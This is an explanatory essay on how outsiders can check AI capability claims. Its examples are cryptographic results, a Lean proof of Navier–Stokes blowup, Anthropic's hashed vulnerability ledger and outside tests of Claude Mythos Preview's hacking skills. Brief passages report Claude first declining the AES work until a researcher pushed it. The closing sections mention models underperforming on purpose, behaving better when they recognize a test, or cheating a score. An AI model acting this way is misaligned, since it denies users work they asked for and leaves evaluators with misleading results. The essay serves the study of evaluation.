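A reader usually has to trust whoever ran a benchmark. Some model outputs don't require this trust because they are hard to produce but easy to check. Someone factoring 8,051 by hand may have to try 23 primes before finding that it equals 83 × 97, but multiplying 83 by 97 takes a few seconds. The person checking the answer doesn't need to know who found the factors or how.

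AI developers announced several results in 2026 that can be checked without the model. A computer can check the easiest in well under a second, while two people took almost a month to check the hardest.

### From a multiplication to a month of reading

RSA-896 is a 270-digit number from a public list of factoring challenges. A widely used kind of encryption is secure only if nobody can factor numbers like it. Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 with Claude's help in September 2026. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, puts the work at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies roughly 1,100 graphics processors running at once.

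In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives both 135-digit factors of the number in full, so anyone can multiply them on a computer. A reader can do part of the check by hand. The factors end in 557,919 and 513,489, and the product of those endings, 286,485,269,391, has the same last six digits as RSA-896. The check is meaningful because Weis didn't choose the number. A developer that chose its own could multiply two primes and then claim to have factored the result.

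Attack code takes a little more work to check. HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by Claude Mythos Preview, that cut the expected work of recovering a small HAWK key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic published demonstration code, and an outsider can test code like this by creating a new key, keeping the secret part on a separate machine, and giving the code only what an attacker would have. If the code recovers the secret, the attack works on small keys. Larger keys remain impractical to break, so the claim that they are weaker than people thought depends on the mathematics in the paper.

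Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. According to Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, but AI results in mathematics now often come with one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that the equations can "blow up," meaning that a fluid's flow can start out smooth and its speed can then grow without limit in a finite time. Anyone can run the check without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

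Someone still has to read the statement that Lean checked. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose a programmer enters this into Lean but leaves out the condition that the numbers be positive. Then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a disproof of what the programmer typed, even though Fermat's theorem is true.

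In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended "challenge files" that fix the statement separately from the proof. A tool such as Comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof proves that statement. Rute warned that the file could misstate the problem, so a person who knows the subject has to read it.

The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. OpenAI proved the two in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. According to Scientific American, most experts leave that force out when they write down the problem, so a reader might wonder whether OpenAI solved the famous problem or an easier one. Lean could not have settled that question, but Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement, treats the problem as solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

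The hardest of these results to check concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version Mythos Preview studied scrambles data in 10 rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview found a faster attack on 7 rounds. The attacker would first need 2¹⁰⁵ encryptions of chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion per second. Nobody can run the attack, so its speed-up can only be calculated. Anthropic estimates it at 200 to 800 times, depending on how running time is measured, and judging which measure is fair takes expertise.

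Claude took a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The researchers were not cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. A Lean proof would help, but someone would first have to write a formal statement of the attack and the resources it requires. That person could make the same sort of mistake as the programmer who forgot "positive."

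Experts also have to judge what a correct result means. In November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the results came from unreleased Claude models. A group of cryptographers published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) two weeks after Anthropic had shared the results with several of them. They found that, against the current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. The attack matters because it shows that scaling up the standards would add less security against quantum computers than people had believed. A reader who knew only that the mathematics was right might have thought the standards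 were broken.

Readers can't check even an easily verified result until the developer publishes it. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude could recover keys from a weakened version of the cipher LEA in under an hour, but had not yet released the full results. Readers had even less information in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in internet cryptography without naming an algorithm.

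### What a correct answer leaves out

RSA-896 has the same factors whoever finds them, so the factors can't show what Claude contributed. Readers depend on Weis for that. Eisele reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that these processors were idle. The software and the hardware therefore account for part of the achievement. Gudipati (2026) notes in *50286...78379 (130-digits)* that the record before September 2026 was RSA-250, a 250-digit number factored in February 2020. That was well before models like Claude existed.

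Human help can matter even when it contains no technical ideas. Claude at first would not work on AES because it thought improving on existing attacks was impossible. An Anthropic researcher told it to try harder and suggested the 7-round version. In three more substantive prompts over the next three days, the researcher rejected simple attacks, refused to let Claude switch to another cipher, and asked for findings worth publishing. Anthropic's claim that Claude made the discovery "almost entirely autonomously" is reasonable, since none of these prompts explained how to attack a cipher, but a customer who accepted Claude's first answer would not have got the result.

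A correct answer, like a single filmed success, doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Easy checking makes repeated attempts practical, because a program can discard the failures without anyone reading them. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts can be good enough for factoring a number or finding a proof. It is much less useful for customer support, where no program can reliably pick the one good reply out of 100. A checked mathematical result is therefore weak evidence about how well the model does work that people have to check themselves.

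The average cost of a success includes the money spent on failures. Anthropic says the HAWK and AES results cost roughly $100,000 each. If four similar projects failed for every one that worked, the average cost of a success would be $500,000. Anthropic lists several other attacks that Claude found, but doesn't say how many searches found nothing.

OpenAI disclosed more about its failures. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and on a few others. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI put the cost of solving that problem in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). These figures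 don't give a success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the other prize problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Readers could check OpenAI's proof on the day it appeared, but not where its ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year on an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that uses the outside force to make the equations blow up. On August 15, Buckmaster and Alpöge used it to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

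OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. Its agents had a Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours later, and the proof also used a force. Live Science reports that Buckmaster called this "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also says it assigned all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which would explain how some came to work on the forced versions without a tip. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI denied that Buckmaster's recent prompts to Codex, its coding tool, could have influenced the system. But OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this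 unlikely.

The proofs do little to show where the agents got the method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's method was similar to the pair's, while OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, so some similarity would be expected in any case. Lean would accept the proof whether the agents had invented the method, read about it in a published paper, or learned it from training data. OpenAI offered to show the pair its prompts, but an investigator would also need records of what the model was trained on.

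This matters for judging the model's ability as well as for assigning credit. Even if OpenAI's account is complete, its staff had reason to think that problems of this difficulty could be solved, and the agents could read earlier research. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to other groups. The proof shows that about 10,000 agents managed this way could solve the problem, but not that a customer could get the same result by typing in the problem.

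### Committing to a result before revealing it

Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published their Euler proof in August to establish what they had by then, but this would have given away their method. A hash commitment lets researchers establish what they had by a given date while keeping it secret. They publish a short code computed from the document, which they can later use to show that the document has not changed.

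A program called a hash function computes the code. Even a tiny change to the document produces a completely different code. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same SHA-256 code, or to reconstruct a document from its code except by guessing the document.

Suppose a vendor of support agents wants to commit to a test result that it will publish in six months:

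1. The vendor writes down the finding: "On March 3, our agent resolved 61 of 100 tickets."
2. It adds a long random value to the text and keeps both secret.
3. It computes the hash of the text and the random value together.
4. It publishes the hash somewhere that other people will save a dated copy.
5. Six months later, it publishes the text and the random value.
6. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the saved copy.

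Without the random value, a competitor could discover the result of a 100-ticket test by hashing the sentence with each of the 101 possible scores and seeing which hash matched. metamorphic_log's *MetamorphicLog.Commitment* describes software that adds a 32-byte value. If that value is random, there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each score, far too many to try. Chainscore Labs calls this protection against guessing "hiding," and uses "binding" for the guarantee that the vendor can't later reveal a different text.

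A matching hash proves that the text existed when the first outside copy of the hash was saved, and that nobody has changed it since. The text could still be false, because a vendor can commit to an invented score. As with registered test plans, a vendor could also commit to ten different scores and reveal only the most favorable, unless it has to publish every hash in one place and can't delete any.

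### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed could help attackers, so Anthropic first tells the people who maintain the software and gives them time to repair it. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. The public list of these hashes is called the ledger. Anthropic (2026) gives the following totals as of November 2, 2026:

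| | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Candidates the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |

The rows are not successive stages of one process. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

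The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. Applying that rate to all 37,966 would give nearly 36,000 real flaws, but the firms have not reviewed 31,590 (83%) of the candidates. The reviewed candidates were not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws. Claude had rated 1,430 (77%) of the 1,868 reviewed findings critical or high in the dashboard's comparison of its severity ratings with the firms'. The rate for the unreviewed candidates could be lower than 94.2% if less severe candidates are more often false alarms, or higher if Claude tends to raise false alarms about severe flaws.

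The overall rate depends almost entirely on the candidates nobody has reviewed:

| If this share of unreviewed candidates is real | Then this share of all candidates is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 94.2% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 99% |

The two extremes are unrealistic, but the published totals don't rule out anything between them. Anthropic could narrow the range by having the firms review just 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random. That would be enough to estimate the share that is real to within about 5 percentage points.

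Among the reviewed candidates, those counted as "confirmed" include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Claude and the firms gave the same severity rating in 88% of cases, but the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. They rated most of the others high, one level lower.

Patches are better evidence, as Anthropic says, because maintainers have little reason to change their code for a flaw that isn't real. The 629 patches amount to 12% of the reports, but this is not a success rate, because patches take time and maintainers are receiving more reports than before.

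These totals all combine Mythos Preview's findings with those of other Claude models, so tests that outsiders ran on Mythos Preview alone are more direct evidence of its ability.

### What the ledger's hashes prove

Each hash covers a document that, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), names the software and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it, and how severe Claude and any outside firm judged it to be. The listed contents don't include a random value, but a long technical description is much harder to guess than a test score. After the repair period ends, Anthropic publishes the document and anyone can recompute the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite an old finding to make it look more serious. The firms and the maintainers still have to judge whether the flaw was real or important.

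The hashes are weaker evidence about dates than they appear. Each entry has a "date committed," but this date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. A skeptical reader should rely only on the date of a copy saved by someone outside Anthropic.

The ledger is also incomplete by design. It has 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates, so at least 30,617 candidates have no entry. Readers can't use it to work out how often Claude was wrong, because Anthropic may never have committed to many of the false alarms.

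Once a finding has an entry, Anthropic never removes its hash. If it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known, it marks the entry "withdrawn". Suppose a ledger of 1,000 entries has 700 revealed findings, 100 withdrawn ones and 200 still secret. The developer has withdrawn 100 of the 800 whose outcome is known, or 12.5%. If it could delete those 100, readers would see only the 700 revealed findings and the 200 secret ones.

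The number of withdrawn entries can overstate the number of false alarms, though, because Anthropic also marks an entry withdrawn when it edits the details of a finding and the finding gets a new hash. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell a false alarm from a corrected typo.

Anthropic uses a separate label, "duplicate," when it learns that two of its entries describe the same flaw. Its total of reported flaws was lower in November 2026 than in October, mainly because it had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. Outsiders could not have found the duplicates from the hashes, because two descriptions of the same flaw have completely different hashes.

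## How outsiders tested Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at attacking software. Over the next few months, a government institute, several security companies and the maintainers of two widely used programs tested parts of that claim, many of them without access to the model.

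### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's own researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), made the technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They described two different skills, finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). They wrote that Mythos Preview could do both, for previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, when a user told it to. One of the flaws had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

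Anthropic restricted access because it feared that attackers would benefit first if everyone got the model at once. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix important software before similar models became common.

Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox, while Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, produced 2. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview had 250 trials, five at each of 50 flaws, so it succeeded 72% of the time. Every trial started from a known flaw, so the test did not measure the ability to find them. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so an exploit that worked in the test would not have been enough to take over a real user's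 machine.

Anthropic's evidence on finding flaws was harder to check. Carlini and colleagues could not describe over 99% of the vulnerabilities because maintainers had not yet fixed them, and they acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify." They published hash commitments for a few. They also reported that reviewers hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

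### What the skeptics said

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate or comparison with existing security tools. The institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that withholding the model even from independent evaluators "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims" while helping Anthropic's image as a safety-first company.

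The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie were more sympathetic in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They called the decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness," but said the public had seen only "a highlight reel." They wanted to know how often the model flagged sound code as flawed, and called for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures.

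They were right that the 89% figure doesn't answer this question, because the reviewers saw only the reports left after a second copy of the model had rejected weak ones. Carlini and colleagues' partial answer was that a standard tool can confirm certain memory errors automatically. All 112 reports of this kind that Opus 4.6 had sent Firefox were real. But many other flaws cause no error that such a tool can detect.

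In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport (2026) doubted that Mythos Preview was much of an advance. It scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he considered solid but incremental progress. The gain can look more impressive when measured by failures, because Mythos Preview failed about half as many tasks. Newport recommended almost entirely discounting AI companies' claims until someone had verified them. He also cited two replications with cheap models, but a reader pointed out that both were the same experiment.

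### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few outsiders able to run the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, each of which tests a particular hacking skill. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

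Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. The exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is about 7% to 65%. The count of full successes is also weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded three times in total, all three successes would belong to the same model about a fifth of the time. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also uses the attempts that fell short.

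AISI later tested a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that success rate is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps so much with the earlier checkpoint's interval that this result alone doesn't show an improvement. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

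The two checkpoints confused the public debate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first checkpoint, so some people concluded that Anthropic had withheld a model no better than one the public could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used the first checkpoint, but Glasswing's members had received the stronger one.

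These tests support the claim that the model can carry out a long attack by itself, but only against easy targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. The tests also provide little evidence of whether the model can find unknown flaws in real software, since AISI had designed the networks to be vulnerable.

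### Repeating the discoveries with cheaper models

Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview could still give other models the code containing the best-known flaws it had found. If a cheap model finds the same flaws, finding them doesn't require Mythos Preview.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort tested eight mostly small, cheap models on two of the showcased flaws, one in the operating system FreeBSD and the other the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. He gave the models the function (a block of code that does one job) that contained each flaw. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, and one other came close. Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which has its own AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, so AISLE would benefit if customers decided they didn't need Mythos Preview.

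A program that answered "vulnerable" every time would also have scored eight out of eight on FreeBSD. After someone raised this problem, Fort gave six models the repaired version of the function, three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms are the main reason recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one serious flaw. A model that always recognizes the flaw, but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions, will report about 1,000 functions. At an hour each, a maintainer will need about six months of full-time work to check them. If a tester gives the model only the flawed function, the tester has already decided where to look, and none of those false alarms can occur.

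In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, measured how much this help matters. It asked five models to find the vulnerability in a whole file, and then in the flawed function alone, with eight runs of each. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was at least partly correct, combining the results for the three leading commercial models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

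| Flaw | Given the whole file | Given only the flawed function |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Even with only the OpenBSD function to read, just one of the 24 runs identified all three parts of the problem.

Semgrep's results undermine the popular reading of Fort's experiment, that any cheap model could have done what Mythos Preview did. But they don't show that older models could never find these flaws. A model that finds a flaw in 5% of runs has a 66% chance of missing it in all eight runs. Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, for nearly $20,000, and did not say how many examined the file with the famous flaw. Semgrep also had no results for Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so its test can't show how far ahead that model was.

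Fort then tested whether a better scaffold could make up for a weaker model. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that has a cheap model examine every file in a codebase and then review its own findings several times. Six models, given the file with the FreeBSD flaw, found it in 13 of 18 runs. In 18 runs on the repaired file, they falsely reported the flaw once. Fort also scanned about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of possible bugs passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with the help of coding assistants, and some were real, previously unreported bugs. All of this cost less than $100. Fort didn't claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way.

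Niels Provos, who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, also tried to replicate the discovery. He reports on the blog of APNIC, an internet registry, that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw when run in his open-source scaffold, and that he then had to steer Opus 4.6 by hand to confirm it. Provos knew that the code contained a flaw, but he later used an improved scaffold and other models to find new flaws in widely used software. Investigations with Claude models cost $30 to $150 each.

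Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models* has a stronger title than its text supports. The text discusses whether public models can "reproduce or at least get meaningful traction on" the findings, which is a much lower standard than reproducing them. Vidoc also sells security services.

The replications make it hard to believe that only Mythos Preview could find serious old flaws. They also suggest that it needed less help than the cheaper models, though nobody compared them directly on the same code.

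### What maintainers found in their own software

Maintainers can judge a model's findings better than most people because they know the code. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of cURL, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Someone else scanned cURL with the model and sent him the report.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg's team decided that one was a real, low-severity vulnerability, three were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" because he saw no evidence that this scan was notably better than those by earlier AI tools, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in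 cURL over the previous eight to ten months.

A short list of flaws could mean that the model was weak or that few flaws were left to find. Epoch AI favored the second explanation and suggested that earlier tools had already found the flaws Mythos Preview would have caught. But later the same month, Stenberg had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project. Unless most of them were in very recent code, the Mythos Preview scan had missed several flaws that other people later found.

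Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had a very different experience. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it fixed a total of 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found about 73% of those 423, including some fixed in other versions of Firefox.

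The new model did not account for all of the increase. Mozilla had already reached 60 to 70 repairs a month in February and March, when it was using Opus 4.6 and building a system to run many searches at once. Over 100 people then contributed code to the April repairs. Measuring how much Mythos Preview added would have required running both models on the same copy of Firefox with the same budget, and Mozilla published no such comparison.

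Mozilla's severity ratings also need careful interpretation. Mozilla usually rates a bug as high severity based on the kind of error it causes, without building an exploit, and most high-rated bugs can't compromise Firefox on their own. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes the company as saying that an "elite human researcher" could have found every bug it had seen.

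Other companies with early access were also impressed. Cloudflare, which ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, called it "a real step forward" but said it was hard to compare cleanly with earlier models. Companies that Anthropic invites may be reluctant to criticize it, but Mozilla published details of some of the bugs so that others could judge them.

Maintainers disagreed with the model's severity ratings much more often than Anthropic's hired reviewers had. Help Net Security reports an analysis by Echo, a software security company, of 27 flaws that had official public identifiers by late May. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, but independent scorers and maintainers agreed with only one of those ratings. Across all 27 flaws, the model's rating matched theirs for 13, or 48%, compared with the 89% agreement Anthropic had announced. It overstated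 the severity of 13 of the other 14. One reason is that severity depends on how people install and protect a program, which its source code may not show. The 27 flaws were not a random sample, but a maintainer with limited time would be unwise to rely on the model's ratings alone.

### Tests of exploit writing

The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance over earlier models came from tests of exploit writing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench, an automatically scored benchmark that uses 41 known and repaired flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of success on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached that level, on 2 flaws, and it used a proprietary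 scaffold.

Chance can't plausibly explain that gap, since the 95% intervals are about 35% to 67% for Mythos Preview and 1% to 17% for the other model. The 21 successes include flaws that Mythos Preview exploited in only one of several trials, so its first-try rate would be lower. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models but gave the full transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results.

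On a larger benchmark, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws in the intended way within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers had switched off some of the usual defenses. Anthropic again ran the trials of both models.

The security company XBOW tested whether models could both find and exploit vulnerabilities. It ran open-source web applications with known vulnerabilities as live sites and counted a success only when the model produced a working exploit. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 50 out of 100 in both tests, Mythos Preview would have missed 29 without the source code and about 22 with it. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

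Ziegler called the model "a major advance" but found its judgment mixed. When XBOW asked whether particular commands were safe to run on a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was also expensive, and XBOW could get better results for the same estimated cost by letting another model work for longer. XBOW sells automated security testing that can run on many companies' models, so it gains if customers believe a model needs a good system around it. It has less reason to exaggerate how good Anthropic's model is.

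### Which parts of the claim held

The claim about exploit writing held up best. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. It also found that several of the benchmarks people had first used to compare the two models were too easy to show a difference between them, so Newport's argument from a single benchmark was weak. Newport also discounted the Firefox exploits because the test left out some of the browser's defenses, but even without those defenses, Opus 4.6 had produced only 2 exploits.

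The claim about finding vulnerabilities was true but narrower than the publicity suggested. Mythos Preview found many real flaws, as Firefox's repairs show. But earlier models could find many too, and Glasswing provided up to $100 million of free use of the model, so the surge in discoveries partly reflects how much more people searched. Epoch thought the model's advantage here was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. The model's severity ratings agreed poorly with maintainers' ratings, which casts some doubt on its judgment of which flaws mattered.

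Anthropic's claim that a general release would have been dangerous remains the least tested. It depends on what attackers would do with the model against defended systems and on how quickly maintainers can repair flaws. The outside tests measured neither. GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence against the claim because GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at writing exploits.

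### After the wider release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and another model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. Epoch described Mythos 5 as modestly better than the preview on cybersecurity benchmarks. According to the security company ExtraHop, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to suspend both models for all customers because of a suspected way to bypass their safeguards. The order shows that officials took the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence of how capable the models were, because a government can act on a developer's description of a risk without measuring it.

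Ziegler had expected Mythos Preview to cost five times as much as an Opus model. Fort put the Mythos Preview price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. XOOMAR reports that Mythos 5 launched at $10 and $50, or 60% less, so XBOW's finding that other models offered better value may not apply to Mythos 5.

Wider access also produced the kind of figures Khlaaf had asked for in April. In August 2026, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* compared many models on one class of web vulnerability. Semgrep ran Mythos through Claude Security, a scanning product. Of the vulnerabilities Mythos reported, 80% were real, but it found only 13.9% of the vulnerabilities present. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, did better on both measures for $4.29 a run. An older Claude model was as accurate as Mythos and found 69%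 more vulnerabilities.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Mythos. Claude Security was looking for many kinds of vulnerability at once, and Semgrep graded Claude Security's answers differently from the other models'. Semgrep also included its own product in the comparison. Even so, a buyer who needs to find this one kind of flaw shouldn't assume that the best model at writing exploits is also the best at finding it.

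## What outside evaluators need

Only some of the outsiders who tested Claude Mythos Preview could run it, and they didn't all have the same checkpoint. To verify a capability claim, evaluators need enough access to the model, enough time to test it, the version the claim is about, and the freedom to publish what they find, all of which the developer usually controls.

### What each kind of access can rule out

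Suppose a model tries 300 times to write an exploit for a known flaw and fails every time. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 300 attempts only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the evaluator can be fairly confident that this model's success rate is below 1% in this set-up. But the model may have failed for reasons other than a lack of ability, and more access lets the evaluator rule out more of them.

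| What the evaluator can do | Explanation for the failures that this helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Bad luck, given enough attempts |
| Switch off the filters on prompts and answers | A filter blocked the exploit |
| Use a version trained without refusals | The model could do the task but refused |
| Read the model's reasoning | The model misunderstood the task or held back |
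| Train the model further | The ability needed only a little practice to appear |
| Inspect and alter the model's internal calculations | The model has a hidden ability that ordinary prompts don't trigger |
| Read the developer's internal records | The developer knows of a set-up in which the model succeeds |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies all access up to reading the model's reasoning as "black-box". Black-box tests can easily show that a model has an ability, since a few genuine successes are enough. Failing to find an ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because nobody can try every prompt.

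"Grey-box" access also lets evaluators train the model further and see some of its inner workings. For example, they might see the probability the model gives to each possible next token as it writes an answer one token at a time. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer gives the chance that the model will produce it. If that chance is one in a million, an evaluator who can't see the probabilities would need about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer even once.

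White-box access lets evaluators inspect all of a model's internal calculations. Researchers have used it on open models to find harmful behavior that prompting alone had not revealed. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model as of January 2026.

Internal records can help outside evaluators check whether a developer's published results are typical of all its results. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, Anthropic provided unredacted internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. Records like these could show that a vendor had published only its best round, which testing the agent would not reveal.

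Evaluators also need access to the model's reasoning and full transcripts to check how it reached its score, because a score can be misleading even when the test ran correctly. A model may underperform on purpose, behave better because it recognizes a test, or cheat by finding a way to score without doing the task. Charnock and colleagues note that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, raised the possibility that the model had recognized it was being tested.

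Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining a type of model access with an amount of information about the model. Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they consider suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2 is grey-box access with substantial information, which they think leading developers could offer now. Level 3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

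### Why developers limit access

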